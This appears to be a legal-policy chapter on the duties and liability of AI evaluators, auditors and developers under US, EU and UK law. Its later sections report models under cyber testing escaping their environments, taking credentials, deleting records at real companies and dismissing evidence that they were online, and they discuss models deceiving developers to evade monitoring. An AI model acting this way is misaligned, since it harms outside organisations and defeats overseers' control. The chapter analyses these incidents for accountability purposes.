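The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons even more tightly. It classes data on their design as "Restricted Data" until the government declassifies it, and the government considers this to include designs that private people work out themselves. Anyone who discloses such data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country risks up to ten years in prison.

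A developer that hires a physicist to check whether its model can describe a working nuclear bomb can't permit her to share a classified answer. Without security clearances, neither of them may be able to tell whether an answer is classified. If her report includes the model's answer as evidence, it could be an illegal disclosure. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, whose specialists have the necessary clearances.

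The courts have never fully settled how far the Act can restrict private speech, and a red-teamer who wanted to resolve the question would have to risk prosecution. In 1979, the government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, before an appeals court had ruled.

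### Safe harbours for uninvited testers

People who test a model uninvited have no contract exempting them from penalties, but a safe harbour can protect them if they keep to stated conditions. The current debate over such protection for AI research began in March 2024, when Longpre and 22 co-authors asked developers to make two promises.

The first was a legal safe harbour, in which a developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no section 1201 claim, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the research. The researchers would test only permitted systems, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

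The second promise, a technical safe harbour, was that developers would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal when they did. For many researchers, a suspension matters more than a lawsuit that may never come, because they need the same accounts for the rest of their work. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Longpre's co-author Reid Southen, an artist, after he investigated whether its image generator copied protected work. Longpre and colleagues withheld most other details to protect researchers' anonymity, and admitted that their informal discussions with colleagues weren't a representative sample. Their evidence doesn't show how much research the suspensions prevented.

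Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made the promise much less useful to someone with findings that might embarrass the company. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. Cohere permitted attacks on its models but did not explicitly promise legal protection, according to a summary of the proposal written for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

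Longpre and colleagues say protection would depend on a person's conduct, so criminals could not get it just by calling themselves researchers, as a developer might fear. Someone who broke the law, stole data or kept a dangerous flaw secret would fail the conditions when a court or the company examined her conduct afterwards. The company could still sue her, and it would have the same duty to prevent misuse as before.

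This answer is convincing for the legal safe harbour, which gives nobody new access and leaves a company its remedies if it can prove bad faith. It is less convincing for the technical safe harbour, because a company has to decide whether to close a suspicious account during the conversation, and by the time it can judge the user's conduct, she may already have the recipe for a poison. The authors recognise this difficulty and suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that independent reviewers hear appeals from people whose accounts a company has closed. Advance approval would reduce the danger but bring back some of the gatekeeping that the proposal was supposed to end.

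Since then, developers have invited attacks on their models mainly through bug bounties. In May 2025, Anthropic offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a general method of defeating its new safeguards against weapons-related questions. In July, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar attack on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent. Applicants needed OpenAI's approval and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes resemble short contracts, since the company chooses the testers, the target and the deadline. They do little to help a researcher who wants to publish a flaw that the company didn't ask about.

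In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. It closely resembles the 2024 proposal. An adopting company agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, refrain from legal action, relax conflicting terms, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. Signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI make a comparable promise to independent evaluators. HackerOne's version covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so it can't authorise attacks on a supplier's or customer's systems.

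A company's safe harbour cannot stop prosecutors from bringing charges. A developer's statement that it authorised the research should defeat most CFAA charges involving its own computers, but it is no defence to charges involving abuse images or nuclear secrets. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommended that governments give clear guidance, and where appropriate their own safe harbours, for testing models that can produce illegal material.

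### The rules for four kinds of tester

| Prohibition | Developer's employee | Contractor | Subcontractor | Uninvited researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Workplace rules normally apply instead | The contract can waive them | Waiver helps only if it extends to her | They apply, unless a safe harbour waives them |
| CFAA: developer's computers | Lawful within her assigned access | Lawful within the agreed scope | Lawful if the developer's permission includes her | Ordinary use of her own account is probably lawful; entering closed areas is not |
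| CFAA: other people's computers | Needs the owner's permission | Needs the owner's permission | Needs the owner's permission | Needs the owner's permission |
| Section 1201 (US) | Developer can permit it for its own software | Developer can permit it for its own software | Same, if the permission includes her | Common research techniques probably fall outside it |
| Abuse images, US federal law | No general testing defence | No general testing defence | No general testing defence | No general testing defence |
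| Abuse images, UK | Needs government authorisation, once regulations allow it | Same; her client's authorisation may not cover her | Same; even less certain that a client's authorisation covers her | Same; she would have to obtain her own |
| US export controls | A foreign national may need a licence to receive controlled technology | Same | Same, even if the contractor has a licence for its own staff | Same, if she obtains controlled technology |
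| US nuclear weapons information | Only the government can permit disclosure | Only the government can permit disclosure | Only the government can permit disclosure | Only the government can permit disclosure |

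## Which statutory duties bind the developer, and which bind the outside evaluator?

Criminal law applies to whoever does the testing, but AI safety statutes place most of their duties on the developer. A developer can hire a contractor to run the tests, draft the safety report or file an incident form, but if the contractor fails to do so, the developer has still broken the law. The regulator will pursue the developer, which may be able to recover its loss from the contractor under their agreement.

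In 2026, Illinois and California also passed laws on auditors. An audit checks whether a company has followed its own rules and the law, whereas an evaluation tests the model itself. The same organisation may do both.

| Law or agreement | When it applies | Who owes the main duties | Outside evaluator's own duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Frontier developers, especially large ones | None | $1 million per violation |
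| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, especially large ones | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Providers of models with systemic risk | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers, especially large ones | Competence, auditing standards and a signed report | $1 million, then $3 million, for developers only |
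| California SB 813 | State criteria due by January 2028 | Auditors that seek state designation | Independence and an annual report | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | From January 2029 | Auditors | Registration, conflict rules and ten years of records | Removal from the registry |
| White House Accord | Since September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | None | None |

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

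Under California's SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess those risks and its safeguards against them. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

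A developer can meet these requirements without hiring an evaluator, by reporting that no outsider tested the model. But large developers must follow their own frameworks, so a promise of outside testing can become enforceable. If a developer promised in its framework to get an outside biological evaluation before every major release, and the evaluator withdrew a week before launch, the developer would have to find a replacement, delay the release or change the framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

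SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could break this rule by saying that an evaluator had found its model safe when the evaluator had tested only for cyberattacks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect a developer that repeated a competent evaluator's honest mistake, but not one that left out the evaluator's warnings. Hiring a competent evaluator can therefore help a developer show that it acted reasonably, though the duty stays with the developer.

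Under SB 53, giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can have outsiders test a model before it has to publish a report. Testing a model also doesn't make the evaluator a frontier developer. The definition of that term refers to the computing power a person has used, so even an evaluator that fine-tunes a model to look for dangerous abilities probably falls outside it, unless the evaluator uses an extraordinary amount of its own computing power.

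New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share nearly identical definitions and requirements with California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard. New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations of their laws, while SB 53 has no comparable clause, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Each state's Attorney General enforces the reporting duties.

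### The EU's evaluation duty

The EU AI Act applies to the "provider" of a model, which is normally the developer. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks. It must also secure the model and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

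Article 55 doesn't require the provider to use outside evaluators. The Act's introductory recitals mention internal testing and independent external testing, but recitals only help to interpret the rules. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. The Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter because the field is so small. A developer that offers too little time or money may also get no suitable applicants, so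 the AI Office would need to look at the terms on offer as well as the length of the search.

Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model without relying on testers the developer chose. It can do this when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

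These experts work for the Commission and must be independent of any AI provider. A strict reading of that requirement could exclude specialists such as SecureBio, which developers have paid for some assessments, while a loose one would let a developer's regular contractor assess that developer for the Commission.

The EU's penalties are much larger than the American ones. For a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

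### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first U.S. state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that has 90 days to hire one.

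The auditor needs no state licence, but it must show it is competent. Evidence can include experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so a firm can staff an audit partly with freelancers. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

An auditor that owns shares in the developer clearly has a banned financial interest. A consultancy that earns money by promoting the developer's products is harder to classify, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might or might not disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic. The ban refers to the auditing organisation rather than its staff, but the audit report must disclose staff members' personal conflicts.

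Illinois auditors will have stronger access rights than most evaluators have obtained by contract. The developer must let them see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its public safety documents, but it can require confidentiality, make auditors read documents on its premises, and restrict note-taking or copying.

The report must explain whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. It must also list the people involved, any conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years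 afterwards.

The audit covers whether the developer followed its framework and met its public reporting duties. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the biological tests it promised, but wouldn't necessarily repeat them. A developer that promised only weak tests and ran them properly could pass the audit with a dangerous model.

The Act imposes duties on auditors, but its penalties apply only to developers. A developer that fails to arrange an audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The Act sets no fine for an auditor that does careless work, although the developer could sue the auditor under their contract.

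### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but it didn't require anyone to hire an auditor. SB 813 sets up a process for recognising expert auditors, and AB 1405 requires auditors who do certain work to register. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

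SB 813 calls the recognised auditors independent verification organisations. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the application process and criteria. Individuals, companies, universities and nonprofits can apply, and the agency must consider their expertise, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they depend on the company they assess. The organisations may charge market rates, but their payment can't depend on the result.

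Designated organisations must report every year on their methods and on any changes to their funding or governance that affect their independence. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing them, taking into account conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses and misleading applications. SB 813 expressly allows developers to operate without one of these organisations.

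An earlier draft of the law gave developers a stronger reason to seek outside certification. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to a digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the enacted law, an audit can count as evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

AB 1405 is stricter because it limits who can do the work. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The definition, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. That would probably include a review of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework, but not ordinary red-teaming, unless it was meant to check a safeguard the developer needed to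 meet a legal duty.

A freelancer who conducts a covered audit alone must register, because the law's definition of an auditor includes individuals. A freelancer working for a registered firm may not have to, because several rules refer to the individuals a firm assigns to an audit, which suggests that the firm's registration covers them. The Government Operations Agency could clarify this in regulations.

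Under AB 1405, registered auditors must describe their services and procedures and say which standards they use. Their audit reports must disclose what they didn't assess and any serious gaps in the evidence or access they had. This would make the disclosure evaluators have sought through AEF-1 a legal requirement for covered audits. The client receives the report, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

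The conflict rules bar auditors from any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't by itself break this rule. Auditors also can't assess systems they helped to design for the client. For example, if Apollo Research had adapted its commercial monitoring tool for OpenAI's use, it might have to refuse to audit OpenAI's monitoring.

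Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit. An earlier draft also banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted version doesn't. A person who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while employed by the developer must wait 12 months before auditing it. This rule may not cover a former independent contractor, because she wasn't "employed", but the general ban on conflicts could still exclude her.

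Auditors registered in California must keep the documents that support their conclusions for ten years. In Illinois, the developer can forbid the auditor to copy or retain materials. A California-registered auditor who did one audit to satisfy both states' laws might therefore be unable to keep those documents unless she negotiated an exception before starting work.

The main penalty under AB 1405 is removal from the registry, after notice and a chance to correct the problem or object. The Government Operations Agency can also refer a case to the Attorney General. The Act sets no specific fine, but California's Unfair Competition Law may allow the Attorney General to seek civil penalties from a business that violates the Act. Licensed accountants can meet many of the conflict-of-interest and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, which will make it easier for large accounting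 firms to enter the field.

### A breach during a contractor's test

Suppose that in March 2027 a California developer sends an unreleased model to an evaluation organisation, which tests the model's ability to attack computers. The model escapes from the organisation's test environment, breaks into a logistics company's systems and copies customer records. The company spends $2 million on repairs, and nobody is injured.

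SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, two of which do not apply here. These are the theft or unauthorised alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and the loss of control over a model, each of which counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts as a critical safety incident, but with nobody hurt, the damage would have to exceed $1 billion. The logistics company's repair bill is 0.2% of that. A fall in its share price wouldn't count toward the threshold, because SB 53 excludes lost equity value.

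The remaining case is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied this definition to the Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal OpenAI test. They thought OpenAI's agents might have used deception, though the agents may simply have used every available means to complete the task. The test was designed to bring out hacking ability rather than deception, so the exclusion for evaluations might not apply. Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish, because the attack had caused limited financial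 harm and no injury.

The definition fits a contractor's test even less well. In the logistics case, the evaluation organisation built the test environment and monitored the model, so a model that fooled the organisation may not have deceived its developer or defeated the developer's controls. A prosecutor could argue that the organisation ran those controls on the developer's behalf, but the statute doesn't address this. If the model just used an internet connection that somebody had left open, it may not have deceived anyone.

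The developer could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the breach. RAISE and SB 315 use the same definition, so the result would probably be the same in New York and Illinois. The Legislature narrowed some of SB 53's categories to incidents that caused actual harm.

Even if the breach did qualify, the deadline for reporting it would depend on who knew about it and when. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. Illinois gives the developer 72 hours from learning enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

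Suppose the evaluation organisation notices the breach on 3 March but tells the developer on 20 March. If only the developer's knowledge counts, the developer has until 4 April to report in California and until 23 March in Illinois. If the organisation's knowledge counts as the developer's, the deadlines are 18 March in California and 6 March in Illinois, and both pass before the developer hears about the breach.

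The deadline probably runs from when the developer itself knows, because that is the natural reading of both statutes. But under section 2332 of California's Civil Code, a company can be treated as knowing what its agent knows and should have passed on. An independent evaluator usually isn't an agent, because it doesn't represent the company in dealings with other people, but it could be one if the developer had also authorised it to deal with affected companies. A contract that requires the evaluator to report any suspected escape to the developer within a few hours would avoid most of this uncertainty.

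The evaluator has no duty of its own to report to the state, and it has weak protection from retaliation if it does. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review an evaluator's.

The EU's Code of Practice is more definite for signatories whose models fall under Article 55. They agree to send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code doesn't require an injury or $1 billion in damage, but there could still be a dispute over whether this breach was serious, or whether the duty already applied to a model that nobody had released in Europe.

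Arnold and Llerena recommend that American laws cover unexpected dangerous capabilities and serious security failures before anyone is hurt. They also want regulators to be able to demand more than a date and a short description. Their proposal would let companies give brief notice first, or report less urgent incidents periodically, because developers may object to filing too many reports and distracting engineers during an emergency. That seems a reasonable exchange, since the state needs to hear about incidents to learn from them.

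### The White House Accord and federal bills

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to NDTV Profit it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

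An external auditor's work under the Accord may be useful, but neither the auditor nor the public has a statutory right to insist on it. A signatory that dismissed its auditor halfway through would face embarrassment but no civil penalty. In Illinois, a developer that failed to arrange its 2028 audit could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

Voluntary promises can become enforceable if companies repeat them in other documents. California's Attorney General could seek a penalty against a large developer that put the Accord's audit commitment into its SB 53 framework and then failed to keep it. A company that advertised an independent audit it never commissioned could also violate consumer protection law.

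Federal bills such as the FRONTIER Act impose no duties on developers or evaluators unless Congress enacts them, and any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. A later federal statute could override the state rules. Illinois also lets developers comply with its rules by following an equivalent federal law that its emergency management agency has designated, but only if that law requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as those Illinois requires.

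### The case for and against compulsory audits

Supporters of compulsory audits don't want developers to be the only judges of their own safety work. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows what an outside reader can add. Compulsory audits would extend such scrutiny to large developers that wouldn't invite it, and would prevent a company from gaining an advantage by avoiding the cost.

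State action also appeals to people who doubt that Congress will act. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) supported California's two bills as a durable framework for safety and accountability.

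The software trade group BSA argued that a California framework for verification organisations was premature, even after the Legislature had removed the proposed state safety commission and made clear that companies needn't hire an auditor. The objection has merit, though BSA's members have an interest in lighter regulation. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but the profession is still working out how to audit a frontier developer, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same controls.

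This is a better argument for delaying audits than for having none. Illinois has left about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits, and California's agency has until 2028 to choose its criteria. Evaluators can use that time to agree on methods, and the first audits will probably expose mistakes that no working group would have predicted.

Cost is a weaker objection for the companies covered by the Illinois law. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That is 0.08% of the annual revenue threshold for a "large" frontier developer. Staff and security would add to the cost, and a detailed audit could cost much more, but a company of that size could probably afford it.

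Independence is a harder problem than cost. OpenAI gave the investigators the credits for free, and they used them on a model from the family involved in the attack. An Illinois developer will likewise choose and pay its own auditor, and it can replace a strict one the following year. Neither Illinois nor California has a public body assign auditors.

Compulsory audits could also lead developers to promise less. An auditor can more easily find a breach of a commitment to three outside evaluations before each release than of a promise to "consider external input where appropriate". Illinois requires companies to justify material changes to their frameworks, which may discourage them from openly weakening existing commitments. To prevent vague promises from the start, the state would have to set minimum tests as well as require an audit.

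More audit laws may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, predicted in MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The first compulsory audits in Illinois won't begin until 2028, so legislators who act in 2027 won't have seen their results.

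## Who is liable when a test damages an outsider's systems?

During 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organisations while being tested in environments run by Irregular, the cybersecurity evaluator. AI safety statutes let a state penalise a developer, but they don't provide compensation for outsiders whose systems are damaged. An organisation that wants compensation has to rely mainly on tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

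### The incidents at Irregular

In these tests, a model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The models ran without some of the safeguards that normally block hacking, because the developers wanted to measure what the models could do. Anthropic told its models in the prompts that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection until late July.

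Anthropic began looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. It stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed the break-in.

In the incident with the most serious impact, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later disclosed that the model had also deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and it then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application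 but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

The other developers gave similar accounts. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data, but its audit was continuing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta said its model had made the same mistake about a name and that Irregular had wrongly allowed the model internet access. Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, and said the model had stopped each time it found the company was real, according to a press report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

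Irregular attributed the first three developers' incidents to the same fault in its test environment but wouldn't say whether the fault had affected other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In a later review, Irregular blamed the matching name on human oversight, but also said that the real domain was little known and that someone can register a matching domain after a test has been designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these explanations imply different causes. The difference might matter to a court, because overlooking an existing company is easier to call careless than failing to predict a new one.

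### Hugging Face and the UK institute

OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, so it has no outside evaluator to share the blame with. About 700 of its agents took part in the attack, stole credentials and reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems, according to the lawsuit described in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Irregular's environment already had an open connection.

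In an evaluation that began on 25 July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the others involved another lab's models. The institute had told the models which systems were off limits, but hadn't explained how they could use the internet. OpenAI reported that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and that the institute contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told The Record that its investigation had found no harm.

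### The evaluator's own negligence

The organisation that ran the test is the obvious defendant. The victim must prove the same elements of negligence as a red-teamer who sues over an illness. If an engineer employed by the organisation left a connection open, the victim doesn't have to sue the engineer, because the organisation is vicariously liable for its employees.

In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that preventing internet access during such tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who heads Gray Swan, was more forgiving, suggesting that following every existing best practice might no longer be enough. His company also tests models, so it would benefit from a lenient standard. His point is stronger when a model escapes through an unknown flaw than when it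 uses a connection that everyone believed was closed.

An evaluator can be found negligent even if its competitors take the same risks. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although most other tugs had none either. Judges and juries can likewise decide that evaluators should have checked their test systems' connections to outside systems, even if no one in the industry did.

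A victim may find it harder to use precautions the evaluator took after the damage as evidence. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor. Under California's Evidence Code, a plaintiff can't use such a precaution to prove earlier negligence, because companies might hesitate to take precautions that could be used against them in court.

Liability also depends on the kind of loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a leaking gas well couldn't recover lost income through negligence claims when the leak hadn't injured their staff or damaged their property. A company that lost customers after news of a break-in could face the same objection. A company whose records were deleted by a model has a better case, but it may still have to persuade the court that data counts as property.

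The evaluator could also argue that the victim's weak security was partly to blame. Anthropic said its models had used basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. California reduces a victim's damages by its share of the fault, so a company that was 10% responsible for a $2 million loss could still recover up to $1.8 million from the evaluator.

### When the developer answers for the evaluator

If the evaluator alone was careless, the developer generally doesn't have to pay, mainly because an independent contractor controls how it does the work and can insure against its own mistakes. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, begins with this rule but lists so many exceptions that a victim has several ways to hold the developer liable anyway.

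A hirer is liable if it carelessly chooses an incompetent contractor and that incompetence causes the harm. Before July 2026, a developer could defend its choice of Irregular by pointing out that other leading developers trusted it. That defense is weaker for a developer that now hires an evaluator without asking how it isolates its tests. A single accident doesn't prove that an evaluator is incompetent, so the victim would need evidence of what the developer knew or could have found out when it signed the contract.

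Careless instructions can also make the hirer liable. Anthropic's prompts didn't say which systems were in scope, and the company acknowledged that a clearer prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The victim would have to show that a reasonable developer would have written a better prompt before the incidents. Anthropic could reply that it was entitled to rely on an environment it thought was sealed.

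A hirer that keeps control over part of the work must use that control carefully. Suppose a developer monitors a test's logs and can halt the model. If the developer ignores an alarm showing that the model has reached a real company's systems, that company could sue the developer for its own carelessness. A general right to inspect the work or receive progress reports usually doesn't create this duty.

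This exception could discourage developers from supervising their contractors, because a lawyer worried about liability might prefer to leave everything to the evaluator. But a developer can require a sealed network and still let the evaluator decide how to seal it, and a developer that checks nothing risks a claim that it was negligent itself. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

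The exception for inherently dangerous work fits these incidents better than it might seem. Courts developed it for jobs such as excavation beside a neighbour's house, where the hirer can see in advance that strangers will be at risk unless the contractor takes special precautions. The court in *Privette* explained that the rule let innocent neighbours recover their losses even if the contractor couldn't pay. *Privette* also limited claims by a contractor's own employees, but that limit depends on their having workers' compensation, so it doesn't apply to a hacked company.

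A developer would have two good replies. The first is that the exception doesn't usually cover ordinary carelessness, such as a builder's driver running a red light, and an engineer who leaves a connection open may just have made an everyday mistake. The victim could answer that containment is the special precaution that makes a hacking test safe. The second is that courts created the exception for physical harm. The victim would find this harder to answer, because a court would have to extend the exception to cover stolen or deleted data.

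A hirer remains responsible for some duties even when it pays someone else to carry them out. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed after a mechanic repaired them carelessly. The California Supreme Court held the driver liable for the collision because she couldn't delegate the duty to maintain her brakes. A victim might argue that keeping a dangerous model contained is a similar duty, especially if the developer promised to do so in its safety framework under SB 53. That argument is untested, and SB 53 leaves enforcement of the framework to the Attorney General.

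UK law also starts from the rule that a hirer isn't vicariously liable for a genuine independent contractor. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Barclays Bank v. Various Claimants* (2020), which concerned a self-employed doctor who had examined the bank's job applicants.

### The developer's own negligence

A victim doesn't need any of these exceptions to hold the developer liable if the developer was careless too. The developer chooses the model, decides which safeguards to disable, and often knows more than the evaluator about how the model behaves. It may therefore have to check the test environment before handing over the model.

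Anthropic's account would help a victim make this case. The company acknowledged that both companies could have checked for internet access before the tests, monitored the tests as they ran, and read the records more thoroughly. Anthropic also said it would approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible, but this is how engineers review an accident and isn't an admission of sole legal liability.

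Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. On that account, most of the responsibility falls on whoever set up and checked the environment. Anthropic later concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, often dismissing evidence that they were on the real internet. Irregular could use that conclusion to argue that the developer that trained the models should bear some of the blame.

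What Anthropic knew beforehand could then matter. It had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards, so a victim could argue that an attack on a real company was foreseeable. Anthropic could answer that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed a problem this severe. METR's independent investigation may help settle the facts, because Anthropic has agreed to let employees share confidential information with METR.

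Under product liability law, a victim can recover for harm caused by a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to products that a manufacturer places on the market. A developer could argue that lending an unreleased model to an evaluator doesn't place it on the market. That argument would be harder to make about a released model such as Claude Opus 4.7, although the developer could say that the test used a special configuration with fewer safeguards.

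### AB 316 and the problem of intent

Since January 2026, California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, has barred developers and evaluators from defending themselves by claiming that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law covers defendants that "developed, modified, or used" the AI, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

AB 316 doesn't make anybody automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another company was more at fault. In a case over a contractor's test, the developer and the evaluator can therefore blame each other, but neither can defend itself by blaming the model.

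The defence would probably fail in many other places too. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it, not a legal agent with its own responsibilities, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, likewise said at a panel in Washington that the law would focus on the company's conduct (Keith, *Panel*, 2026).

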